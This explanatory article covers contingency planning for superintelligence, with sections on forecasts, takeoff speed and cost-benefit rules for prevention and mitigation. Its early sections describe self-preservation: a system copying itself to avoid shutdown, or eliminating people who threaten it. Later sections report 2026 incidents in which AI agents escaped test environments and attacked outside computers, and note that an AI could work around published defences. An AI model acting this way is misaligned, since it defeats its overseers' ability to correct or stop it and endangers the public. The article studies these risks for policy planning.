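# Contingency planning for digital superintelligence: preparing for its arrival while lowering its probability

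## What superintelligence is and what a contingency plan for it covers

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Nobody has built it yet, but some companies are openly trying, including Meta, which opened its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only purpose is to build it. A contingency plan for superintelligence is the set of decisions, powers and resources that a government, company or international body puts in place beforehand in case someone succeeds. Part of the plan is prevention, which means lowering the probability that superintelligence arrives, or that it arrives before anyone can show that people can control it. The rest is mitigation, which means reducing the harm if it arrives anyway.

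### The basic terms

Many later authors start from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A large company can do things that no single employee could, but Bostrom did not regard it as an intellect. He also excluded the scientific community, noting that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. He left open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it has experiences of its own.

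Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It refers to AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, such as a system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software about as well as the firm's own staff. Usage varies, so two forecasts of "AGI" may concern different events. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses AGI to mean human-level AI and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to mean AI beyond that level.

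Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, by Bostrom's figure, so training a model on the whole machine for one day would have used about 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. Most proposed legal thresholds refer to training compute, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

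Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) explains the difficulty by comparing it to a contract. Party A relies on Party B to do something, but A cannot list every circumstance in which it would want B to act differently. A very capable B can then follow the wording while defeating its purpose. Economists know this problem from dealings between companies; with AI, A is a person and B is a machine. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's later book, repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

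Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. The usual explanation for why this might happen does not assume malice. It rests on what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will generally get further with its final goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps the goal unaltered and acquires resources. For example, if operators decide to cancel a long project, a system that optimises for completing it has a reason to copy itself to other computers before they can switch it off. Bengio describes much the same sequence, and adds that the copies would need electrical power and that a system controlling robots might even try to eliminate the people who threatened its survival.

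### Recursive self-improvement and the speed of the transition

An AI system that is good enough at AI research could work on its own successor. Bostrom described this process in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). A "seed AI" designs a smarter version of itself, that version designs a better one, and each round takes less time than the one before. This is called recursive self-improvement, and the rapid gains that might follow are called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought the explosion could take weeks or even hours, though he also allowed for a gradual transition with several systems side by side.

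In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he reduced the matter to a ratio, which the researcher Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, set out for an online reading group:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While a fixed team of people works on a problem of constant difficulty, intelligence rises at a constant rate. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. If *I* is the level of intelligence, *R* is the recalcitrance, and the effort after crossover is *kI*, so that a smarter system contributes proportionally more, then intelligence grows at a rate of *kI*/*R*. With *R* constant, growth is exponential, and intelligence doubles every (*R* ln 2)/*k* units of time. If *R* falls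 as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the result is an explosion. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence again rises at a constant rate. The formula alone doesn't determine which of these happens. The disagreement is about how close crossover is and how recalcitrance changes after it.

"Takeoff" means the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

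A legislature that needs a year to pass a statute could pass a law, watch it fail and amend it many times during a thirty-year takeoff. In an eighteen-month takeoff it would get one attempt, and in a three-day takeoff it could use only the powers already in force. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, a slow takeoff would likewise let developers correct faults they find in their safety methods before the systems become much more powerful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that institutions would by default have no time for long deliberation or trial and error, and that they have to prepare beforehand.

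Several people found the argument for speed weak when it appeared, and Grace herself did not think it held. She used Google to illustrate how far off crossover might be. If the company made web search 10% faster, and its employees spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop has little effect until a product does a large share of its maker's work. She also looked for evidence that more effort speeds up progress. In renewable energy, the one field she checked, public funding jumped around 1980 and later fell back, while the measures of technical progress continued in surprisingly straight lines.

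The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, objected that intelligence is a collection of many mental skills that can't be improved all at once, so one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Bengio, also a skeptic at the time, suspected that growing complexity might limit AI research, and that perhaps the same limit keeps whales and elephants from being smarter than people despite their larger brains.

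These objections date from 2014 and 2015, before AI systems could write much working software, and Grace's calculation about Google would need new numbers today. Hanson's point and the possibility of a wall are harder to check. Even if takeoff is slow, plans made for a fast one would still work, though emergency powers would stay in law longer than needed. A plan that relies on having years to adjust would be of little use if takeoff were fast.

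### What a plan contains

Emergency managers have long prepared for events that may not happen, and they commonly divide the work into four phases. *Mitigation and the Emergency Management Cycle*, from the United States' federal disaster agency, FEMA, lists these as mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. Its "mitigation" includes work that other people would call prevention. *Phases of Emergency Management*, from the emergency office of Le Sueur County, Minnesota, uses the word both for preventing an emergency and for reducing the effects of an unavoidable one, and gives flood insurance as an example. A FEMA training course separates prevention from mitigation. The separation is important for superintelligence because a law that stops a company from training a system and a hospital's ability to run without its computers require different people, budgets and powers. The first phase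 in the table is therefore prevention, and mitigation is part of the other three.

| Phase | A town on a river | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep new houses off the flood plain; build a levee | Restrict the most dangerous development until developers can show control |
| Preparedness | Mark evacuation routes, store food and water, hold drills | Decide who may order a shutdown, and rehearse it |
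| Response | Rescue people in the first hours and days | Isolate the system and keep essential services going |
| Recovery | Rebuild on higher ground | Replace compromised computers and restore public authority |

Such plans also need a trigger, which is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that starts a specified part of the plan. For the town, it might be a certain reading on the river gauge. A pandemic plan has the same parts. Its trigger is cases of an unfamiliar infection, and its preparations include vaccine research and hospital beds.

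The four-phase scheme has a known weakness that an AI plan could easily share. Rosenberg (2024), writing for a university that teaches emergency management, complains that the familiar circular diagram trains people to equate preparedness with preparing for the response, so recovery gets far less planning. An AI plan might include a detailed procedure for switching off data centres but nothing on how banks and hospitals that had come to depend on them would work the next morning. Resilience, the ability of infrastructure and institutions to keep working through a shock and recover from it, deserves its own planning.

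### Where the comparison with floods fails

FEMA's course describes disasters as "recurring events", and the method depends on their recurrence. The agency can cite a National Institute of Building Sciences estimate that each dollar of federal mitigation grants saves up to six dollars, because there have been many floods and engineers have measured the damage. There is no such record for superintelligence. The AI incidents of 2026, in which agents at OpenAI got out of their test environments and attacked outside computers, provide some evidence, but those systems were well short of superintelligence. Planners have to rely on arguments, experiments on weaker systems, and exercises.

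Planning for superintelligence also differs from planning for a flood because an AI system with internet access could find a published defence and work around it. For this reason, Bengio wants researchers to keep much of their work on countermeasures secret, as military laboratories do. But secrecy also hides the plan from outside critics who would ordinarily find its faults.

The most serious difference is that recovery may be impossible. After even the worst flood, neighbouring towns and a national government remain, and there is time to rebuild. Human extinction would leave nobody to rebuild, and people might never regain control from a system that has spread across the world's computers and can outthink those trying to remove it. A plan can only help with outcomes like these before the event or in its first moments, so prevention matters far more than it does in flood planning.

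### Three outcomes to plan for

Superintelligence may not arrive, because prevention works or because the technology stalls, and a plan should cover that case too. Emergency powers should lapse, and somebody has to justify the burdens of the precautions, including any medical or economic benefits that a restriction delayed. Some danger from AI would remain. Bengio noted in a written statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that a system able to design a lethal and highly transmissible virus would be very dangerous even if it were poor at everything else.

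Superintelligence may arrive with no one in control of it. Most writing on the subject concerns this outcome, and the speed of the takeoff matters most in this case.

A superintelligence may also do exactly what a few people tell it to do. In that case, alignment in the narrow sense of obedience to the operator has succeeded, and the harm comes from the operators. Bengio writes that a handful of people who controlled superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history, which would plainly contradict democracy. Governments already use surveillance to stay in power, and an obedient superintelligence could keep them there permanently.

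Precautions against an uncontrolled system can make this last outcome more likely. If a state licenses only two or three laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems and forbids the rest to publish, fewer people can lose control of one, but those who run the licensed laboratories acquire a dangerous amount of power. Bengio concedes that licensing and limits on open distribution both carry this risk. He proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, with mostly public funding and rules against using the technology for military or economic dominance, so that no single failure or coup determines the outcome. It is doubtful that governments would fund such laboratories and then not interfere with them.

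A fourth possibility, the one people hope for, is a superintelligence that is safe and accountable to the public. This outcome requires no emergency response, but a plan can easily prevent it, for instance by giving a small body control during a crisis with no way to take it back.

### How the idea developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, it would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good favoured building one, and his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided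 that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that shorter quotations often omit. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, which shows the risk of basing a plan on a single date.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology had become so dangerous that the only realistic course was "relinquishment". A news report from the time, archived by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, quotes him as proposing to limit dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited the US decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and expected verification to require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. The futurist Max More replied in *Embrace,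 Don't Relinquish, the Future* that Joy had joined a centuries-old line of theocrats and autocrats who attacked the pursuit of knowledge. Joy's idea survives in the 2026 bills to ban superintelligence.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) moved the discussion from whether to build such a machine to how anyone could survive building it. He argued that catastrophe was the default outcome, and he found dangers in most of the control methods he examined. He proposed that society pursue "differential technological development", slowing the technologies that raise the risk and speeding up those that lower it. Brundage admired the book but thought this proposal was underdeveloped, since Bostrom gave little guidance on which technologies to speed up or how.

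By 2023 Bengio had changed his mind about the danger. In a post on his website introducing his *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he asked whether the stakes called for a plan B even if catastrophe were improbable. His answer, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, was that humanity needs a "Plan B" alongside regulation and safety research. He supported regulation but did not expect it to be enough. Some countries will have weak rules or none, companies and armies under competitive pressure will cut corners, criminals will ignore the law, and careless people will break it by accident. The rules may also come too late, since nobody yet knows the best way to test for catastrophic risk.

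Bengio's proposals for Plan B are more contentious than his case for having one. He wants defensive AI systems that are more intelligent than any rogue system they might face, which comes close to asking trustworthy people to build superintelligence first. He admits that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that the defenders could lose control of their own. A government can accept his reasons for wanting a second plan and still choose different measures for it.

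## Deciding whether to treat superintelligence as a likely event

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match skilled people, and few have tried to predict when superintelligence will arrive. A planner can act before they agree, because an unlikely event can still be worth preparing for, just as most towns that build levees don't expect a flood next year. The planner needs a planning assumption, which is an estimate of how likely a stated event is within a stated period, precise enough to weigh against the cost of preparing. On present evidence, the probability of superintelligence is high enough to justify the cheaper preparations now, but the forecasts are too far apart to show whether the expensive ones are justified.

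RAND, a policy research organisation, took a similar view in a paper on AGI and American national security that gave no estimate of when AGI would arrive. Jim Mitre, one of its authors, said in an interview that AGI was plausible and would have such great consequences that it was prudent to think them through. That is a good reason to start planning, but a finance ministry can't use it to work out how much to spend.

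### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the April and May 2026 round, which used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Strictly, panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would one day agree that such a system exists. The institute revised an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this type, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

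AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a wider population. It invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and its September 2026 results use 1,580 of their answers, from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the response rate as 10% and adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented. The respondents put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The 56-year gap is puzzling because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and AI Impacts has no firm explanation for it. Changing the wording of the question changed the answer by more than most experts differ from each other.

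On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to the public, the "first general AI system" has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things. Assembling the car takes some skill with robots, which the panel's definition of AGI does not require.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave the median dates of researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think it likely that 2027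 will bring an AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. They also forecast AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence, although it need not be better by a wide margin.

| Forecast | Date of answers | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
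| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
| AI Impacts, as given by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
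| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

*My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, takes an intermediate view, putting the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Company leaders tend to be bolder. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicting AI broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He knows more than outsiders about his company's models, but his need to raise money for the company may bias his forecast.

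The AI Futures forecasts of August and November are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, so a planner has to adjust them for the chance that someone does. If a substantial slowdown has a 30% chance and would rule out arrival before 2028, the range of 35–65% falls to about 25–45%.

### Turning the panel's answer into a probability

The expert panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving at all. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it arrives, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same calculation with the panel's other dates gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

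Multiplying the two medians gives only an approximation, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three experts give AGI an 80%, 30% and 90% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives forecasts for 2050 of 8%, 15% and 81%, with a median of 15%. We would need the real panel's individual answers to know how far its median forecast is from 40%.

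Superintelligence may also arrive later than AGI. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts on the length of this gap more than a decade before posting the results as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within thirty. The speed of takeoff remains as disputed as it was then. A planner who is cautious about takeoff might guess that, if AGI arrives by 2039, superintelligence has a 25% chance of following by the same date. With a 20% chance of AGI by then, the chance of superintelligence is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. It could be somewhat higher, since a superintelligence that a company kept secret, or that was very expensive to run, would not count as AGI under the panel's definition.

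### What the capability trends add

Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon rely heavily on measured trends, and the best known is the growth in AI models' time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months.

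The panel underestimated the pace of progress. When its spring survey began, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, but growth from 3.1 to 8 hours takes only about five and a half months if the horizon doubles every four months. Insiders made the same mistake. In February 2026, a METR researcher writing on Planned Obsolescence called forecasts from mid-January "much too conservative".

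However, the measure has nearly run out of tasks long enough to test the leading models. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The leading models had already reached about that level on the 50% measure, so the measure can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

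The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a third to half as long for typical tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 320-hour tasks of the first kind and five- to eight-hour tasks of the second. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubt that any particular horizon marks the arrival of an automated coder.

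They prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub> 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a starting uplift of 1.04, which he regards as about the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

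The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 in August 2026 and its growth at 15 points a year. The index can show whether general progress is accelerating, but no score on it corresponds to superintelligence.

In November 2026 METR published the first outside estimate of acceleration based on a company's internal records. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to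 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

This report was the main reason for AI Futures' large revision in November. Their model had put the chance of so much acceleration by that month at less than 4%, and they have not worked out why it was wrong. They may now have overcorrected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The index could also be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz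 accepts that this was a fair reading of the public models but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Outsiders can't settle the point. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them, arguing that the details would help others go faster.

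The forecasters' record should also make a planner cautious. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. A critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts replied that this average relies on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) also shows forecasters moving their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026.

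The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as plausible before 2030. A planner should consider all three and use at least two probabilities. The two used here are 5% by 2039, based on the expert panel and the guess about takeoff, and 25–45% before 2028, based on AI Futures after allowing for a slowdown.

### When preparation is worth its cost

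Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives within the planning period, *C* the cost of the plan, and *B* the loss that the plan would avert if it did arrive. Preparing is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *B*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government could spend $2 billion on backup systems and a rehearsed shutdown procedure, and that these would reduce the damage from an uncontrolled system by $200 billion, mostly by restoring payments, hospitals and electricity sooner. The plan is worth its cost if the probability of such a system is above 2 ÷ 200 = 1%. Even at 5%, its expected benefit is $10 billion.

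A planner may well doubt that the procedure would work against something so capable, and that doubt can matter as much as doubt about the forecast. With a one-in-ten chance of working, the procedure would avert an average of $20 billion in losses if superintelligence arrived, and the threshold for adopting the plan would rise to a 10% probability of arrival. At 5%, the plan's expected benefit would be $1 billion, which is less than its $2 billion cost. At 25%, the plan would still be worth adopting.

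It makes more sense to apply the rule to each measure than to a whole plan. An annual shutdown drill that costs $5 million and would avert $5 billion in losses is worth running at any probability above 0.1%. A halt to development that costs $500 billion in delayed medical and economic benefits, and would avert $2 trillion in losses, needs a probability above 25%. The drill is therefore justified on either forecast, while the halt fails on the lower one and is borderline on the higher. For the halt, it makes sense to draft the law and decide in advance what evidence would bring it into force.

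Some regulators prefer to set a fixed limit on risk rather than estimate losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The article reports on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts put 18 of 24 AI risks above that level for 2025–2030. Their answers don't replace a forecast of superintelligence, because they cover every kind of AI and count a $100 billion financial loss as a catastrophe.

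### How early to start

A plan that takes five years to build must start five years before the cumulative probability of superintelligence passes the plan's threshold. The first version of the $2 billion plan has a threshold of 1%, and the lower forecast is 5% by the end of 2039. If the probability accumulates evenly from mid-2026, it passes 1% in early 2029, and the work should have started in early 2024. If it grows with the square of the time elapsed, so that most of it falls in the later years, it passes 1% in mid-2032, and the work should start in mid-2027. Even a planner who trusts the lower forecast therefore has little or no time to spare.

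If the AI Futures forecast is right, a five-year project would probably finish too late, so money should go first to things that take months, such as deciding who has the authority to order a shutdown. The five-year project may still be worth starting because it would help if superintelligence arrived after 2031, but the planner should count only those later arrivals in *p*. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should nothing happen in 2027.

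### Doubts about current methods

Some prominent researchers think the present approach to AI won't lead to superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. In September 2026, he disputed claims that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

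Many researchers share at least part of this view. The technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and only 3.9% thought it impossible. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, which counts against the sceptics, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this evidence is weaker.

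Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about language models, someone may find the missing method, and LeCun is looking for it. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so their argument supports a wider range of dates more than it supports a late one. It also makes an early arrival less likely. A planner who gives the sceptics even odds of being right, and assumes that nothing will arrive before 2028 if they are, would halve the 25–45% estimate to roughly 12–23%. At that probability, the $2 billion plan still passes easily, but the $500 billion halt now fails.

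### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology before they benefit from it. They also argue that capability is different from power, since a system may score very well on tests and still have little influence on events unless people give it access and authority. They therefore prefer resilience to drastic controls, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

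Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that ordinary businesses will adopt AI slowly. Astral Codex Ten, which predicts AGI far sooner than they do, gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. But slow adoption gives little protection against loss of control. A developer can use a new model on the day it finishes training, and the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in July 2026 did so during a test, which didn't depend on customers adopting them. The argument is more useful for deciding which measures to fund first. Working backups for hospitals and banks, for example, are worth having whether Narayanan and Kapoor or AI Futures are right.

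Other critics say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms such as misinformation and biased decisions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that such talk has driven the investment and hype that critics blame on it, and suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Money and officials' time are still limited, so *C* should include the work they would otherwise have gone to.

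### When huge stakes justify anything

An obvious weakness of the planning rule is that almost any *p* satisfies it if *B* is large enough. Suppose that extinction would kill eight billion people and that a government values each life at $10 million, for a total loss of $80 quadrillion. A plan certain to prevent it would be worth $80 billion if the probability of extinction were one in a million, and still worth $80,000 if it were one in a trillion. Anyone with a frightening enough story could claim the same. Because nobody can tell a probability of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, the plan's calculated value would depend on a made-up number.

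Planning for superintelligence does not require such numbers. The $2 billion plan passed at a 5% probability by counting only a $200 billion loss, not extinction, and it would still pass if the true probability were only 2%. An error of that size matters much less than a thousandfold error in a tiny probability. The chance of the very worst outcomes doesn't look tiny either. In AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, though IDM cites an earlier forecasting tournament that put extinction from AI this century near 3%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds to people who dismiss such scenarios by citing the many leading experts who signed a statement on extinction risk. The signatures show that the concern is respectable, but the surveys are more useful to a planner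 because they give probabilities.

The objection still applies to plans that are unlikely to work, because a plan's expected benefit depends on the chance that superintelligence arrives and the plan changes the outcome. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving, but a proposed defence has only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it, the combined chance is one in five million, and only an enormous *B* could justify the expense. Before paying for such a defence, a government should ask its proponents for evidence that it would work.

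## Dividing effort between lowering the probability and limiting the harm

After choosing a planning assumption, a planner must decide how to divide effort between prevention and mitigation. Both deserve a share, because neither is likely to remove the whole risk. The split should depend on how much of the remaining risk each would remove with the next dollar or the next month of a minister's attention. For superintelligence, most of the political effort should go to prevention, since little may work once an uncontrolled system exists, but much mitigation is cheap enough to fund anyway.

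### The expected-loss model

Let *p* again be the probability of arrival within the planning period, *q* the probability that a catastrophe follows if superintelligence does arrive, and *L* the loss from that catastrophe. Then

expected loss = *p* × *q* × *L*.

Prevention mostly lowers *p*, though requiring developers to demonstrate control before going further also lowers *q*. Mitigation lowers *q* by keeping an emergency from becoming a catastrophe, or lowers *L* by reducing the damage.

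The table shows the joint risk, *p* × *q*, for a planner who thinks arrival is likely and for one who thinks it is very unlikely. In both cases *q* is set to 0.2, only for illustration.

| Action | Joint risk if *p* = 0.5 | Joint risk if *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Cut *p* by a fifth | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| Cut *q* by a fifth | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| Cut both by a fifth | 0.064 | 0.00128 |

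Cutting *q* by a fifth lowers the joint risk by 0.02 in the first case and by 0.0004 in the second. If *L* is $1 trillion, that mitigation is worth $20 billion to the first planner and $400 million to the second. A $2 billion programme would therefore be well worth its cost to the first planner but not to the second.

Some prevention keeps its value when *p* is small. Suppose only one laboratory has any chance of building superintelligence, and that chance is 1%. Closing it lowers *p* by 0.01 and the joint risk by 0.002, the same reduction in risk as lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.49. A planner who thinks arrival is unlikely should therefore look for a few specific projects to restrict, and otherwise mainly fund preparations that would also help in a cyberattack or a power failure. Planners who think arrival is likely also need a large mitigation programme.

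Each cut removes 0.02 by itself, but the last row shows that together they remove only 0.036, because each leaves less risk for the other to reduce.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have studied this choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Replacing a house's old wiring is self-protection against fire, while installing sprinklers is self-insurance. Market insurance pays compensation but doesn't make a fire less likely or less destructive.

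Two measures are substitutes if more of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, since a homeowner with generous fire insurance has less use for sprinklers. In *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, Bourgeon and Picard (2026) found that this rule can fail when losses vary in size and insurers charge well above the expected claim.

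Market insurance and self-protection can be complements, provided the insurer can see a homeowner's new wiring and lowers the premium for it. If the insurer can't see the wiring, the homeowner pays for it and the insurer gets most of the benefit. Healthcare Economist, a blog, quotes Ehrlich and Becker's conclusion that insurance would then usually discourage self-protection, a problem known as moral hazard.

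No insurer could compensate a whole country for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, so a government has to rely on self-protection and self-insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) analyses this situation using an imaginary island that floods every other year without dikes, every six years with 6-foot dikes, and every eleven years with 15-foot dikes. The island can also stockpile food. To have 100 tonnes ready for each flood, it must save all 100 in a single dry year without dikes, 20 tonnes a year over five dry years with the lower dikes, or 10 tonnes a year over ten with the higher ones. Dikes make the stockpile easier to build up, so in this respect the two are complements. But the stockpile also makes each flood less harmful, which weakens the case for dikes.

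Ihori and McGuire's main finding is that self-insurance can push out self-protection completely when a government gives the two jobs to separate agencies that don't coordinate. They call this self-inflicted moral hazard. Suppose a flood costs the island $100 million, and full self-insurance spreads the cost evenly over the years. The island then pays $50 million a year without dikes and about $17 million with 6-foot dikes, so dikes that cost $10 million a year are well worth building. But a dike agency that counts only the harm from floods would never build them, because a fully insured island is as well off in a wet year as in a dry one, and the saving appears in the other agency's budget.

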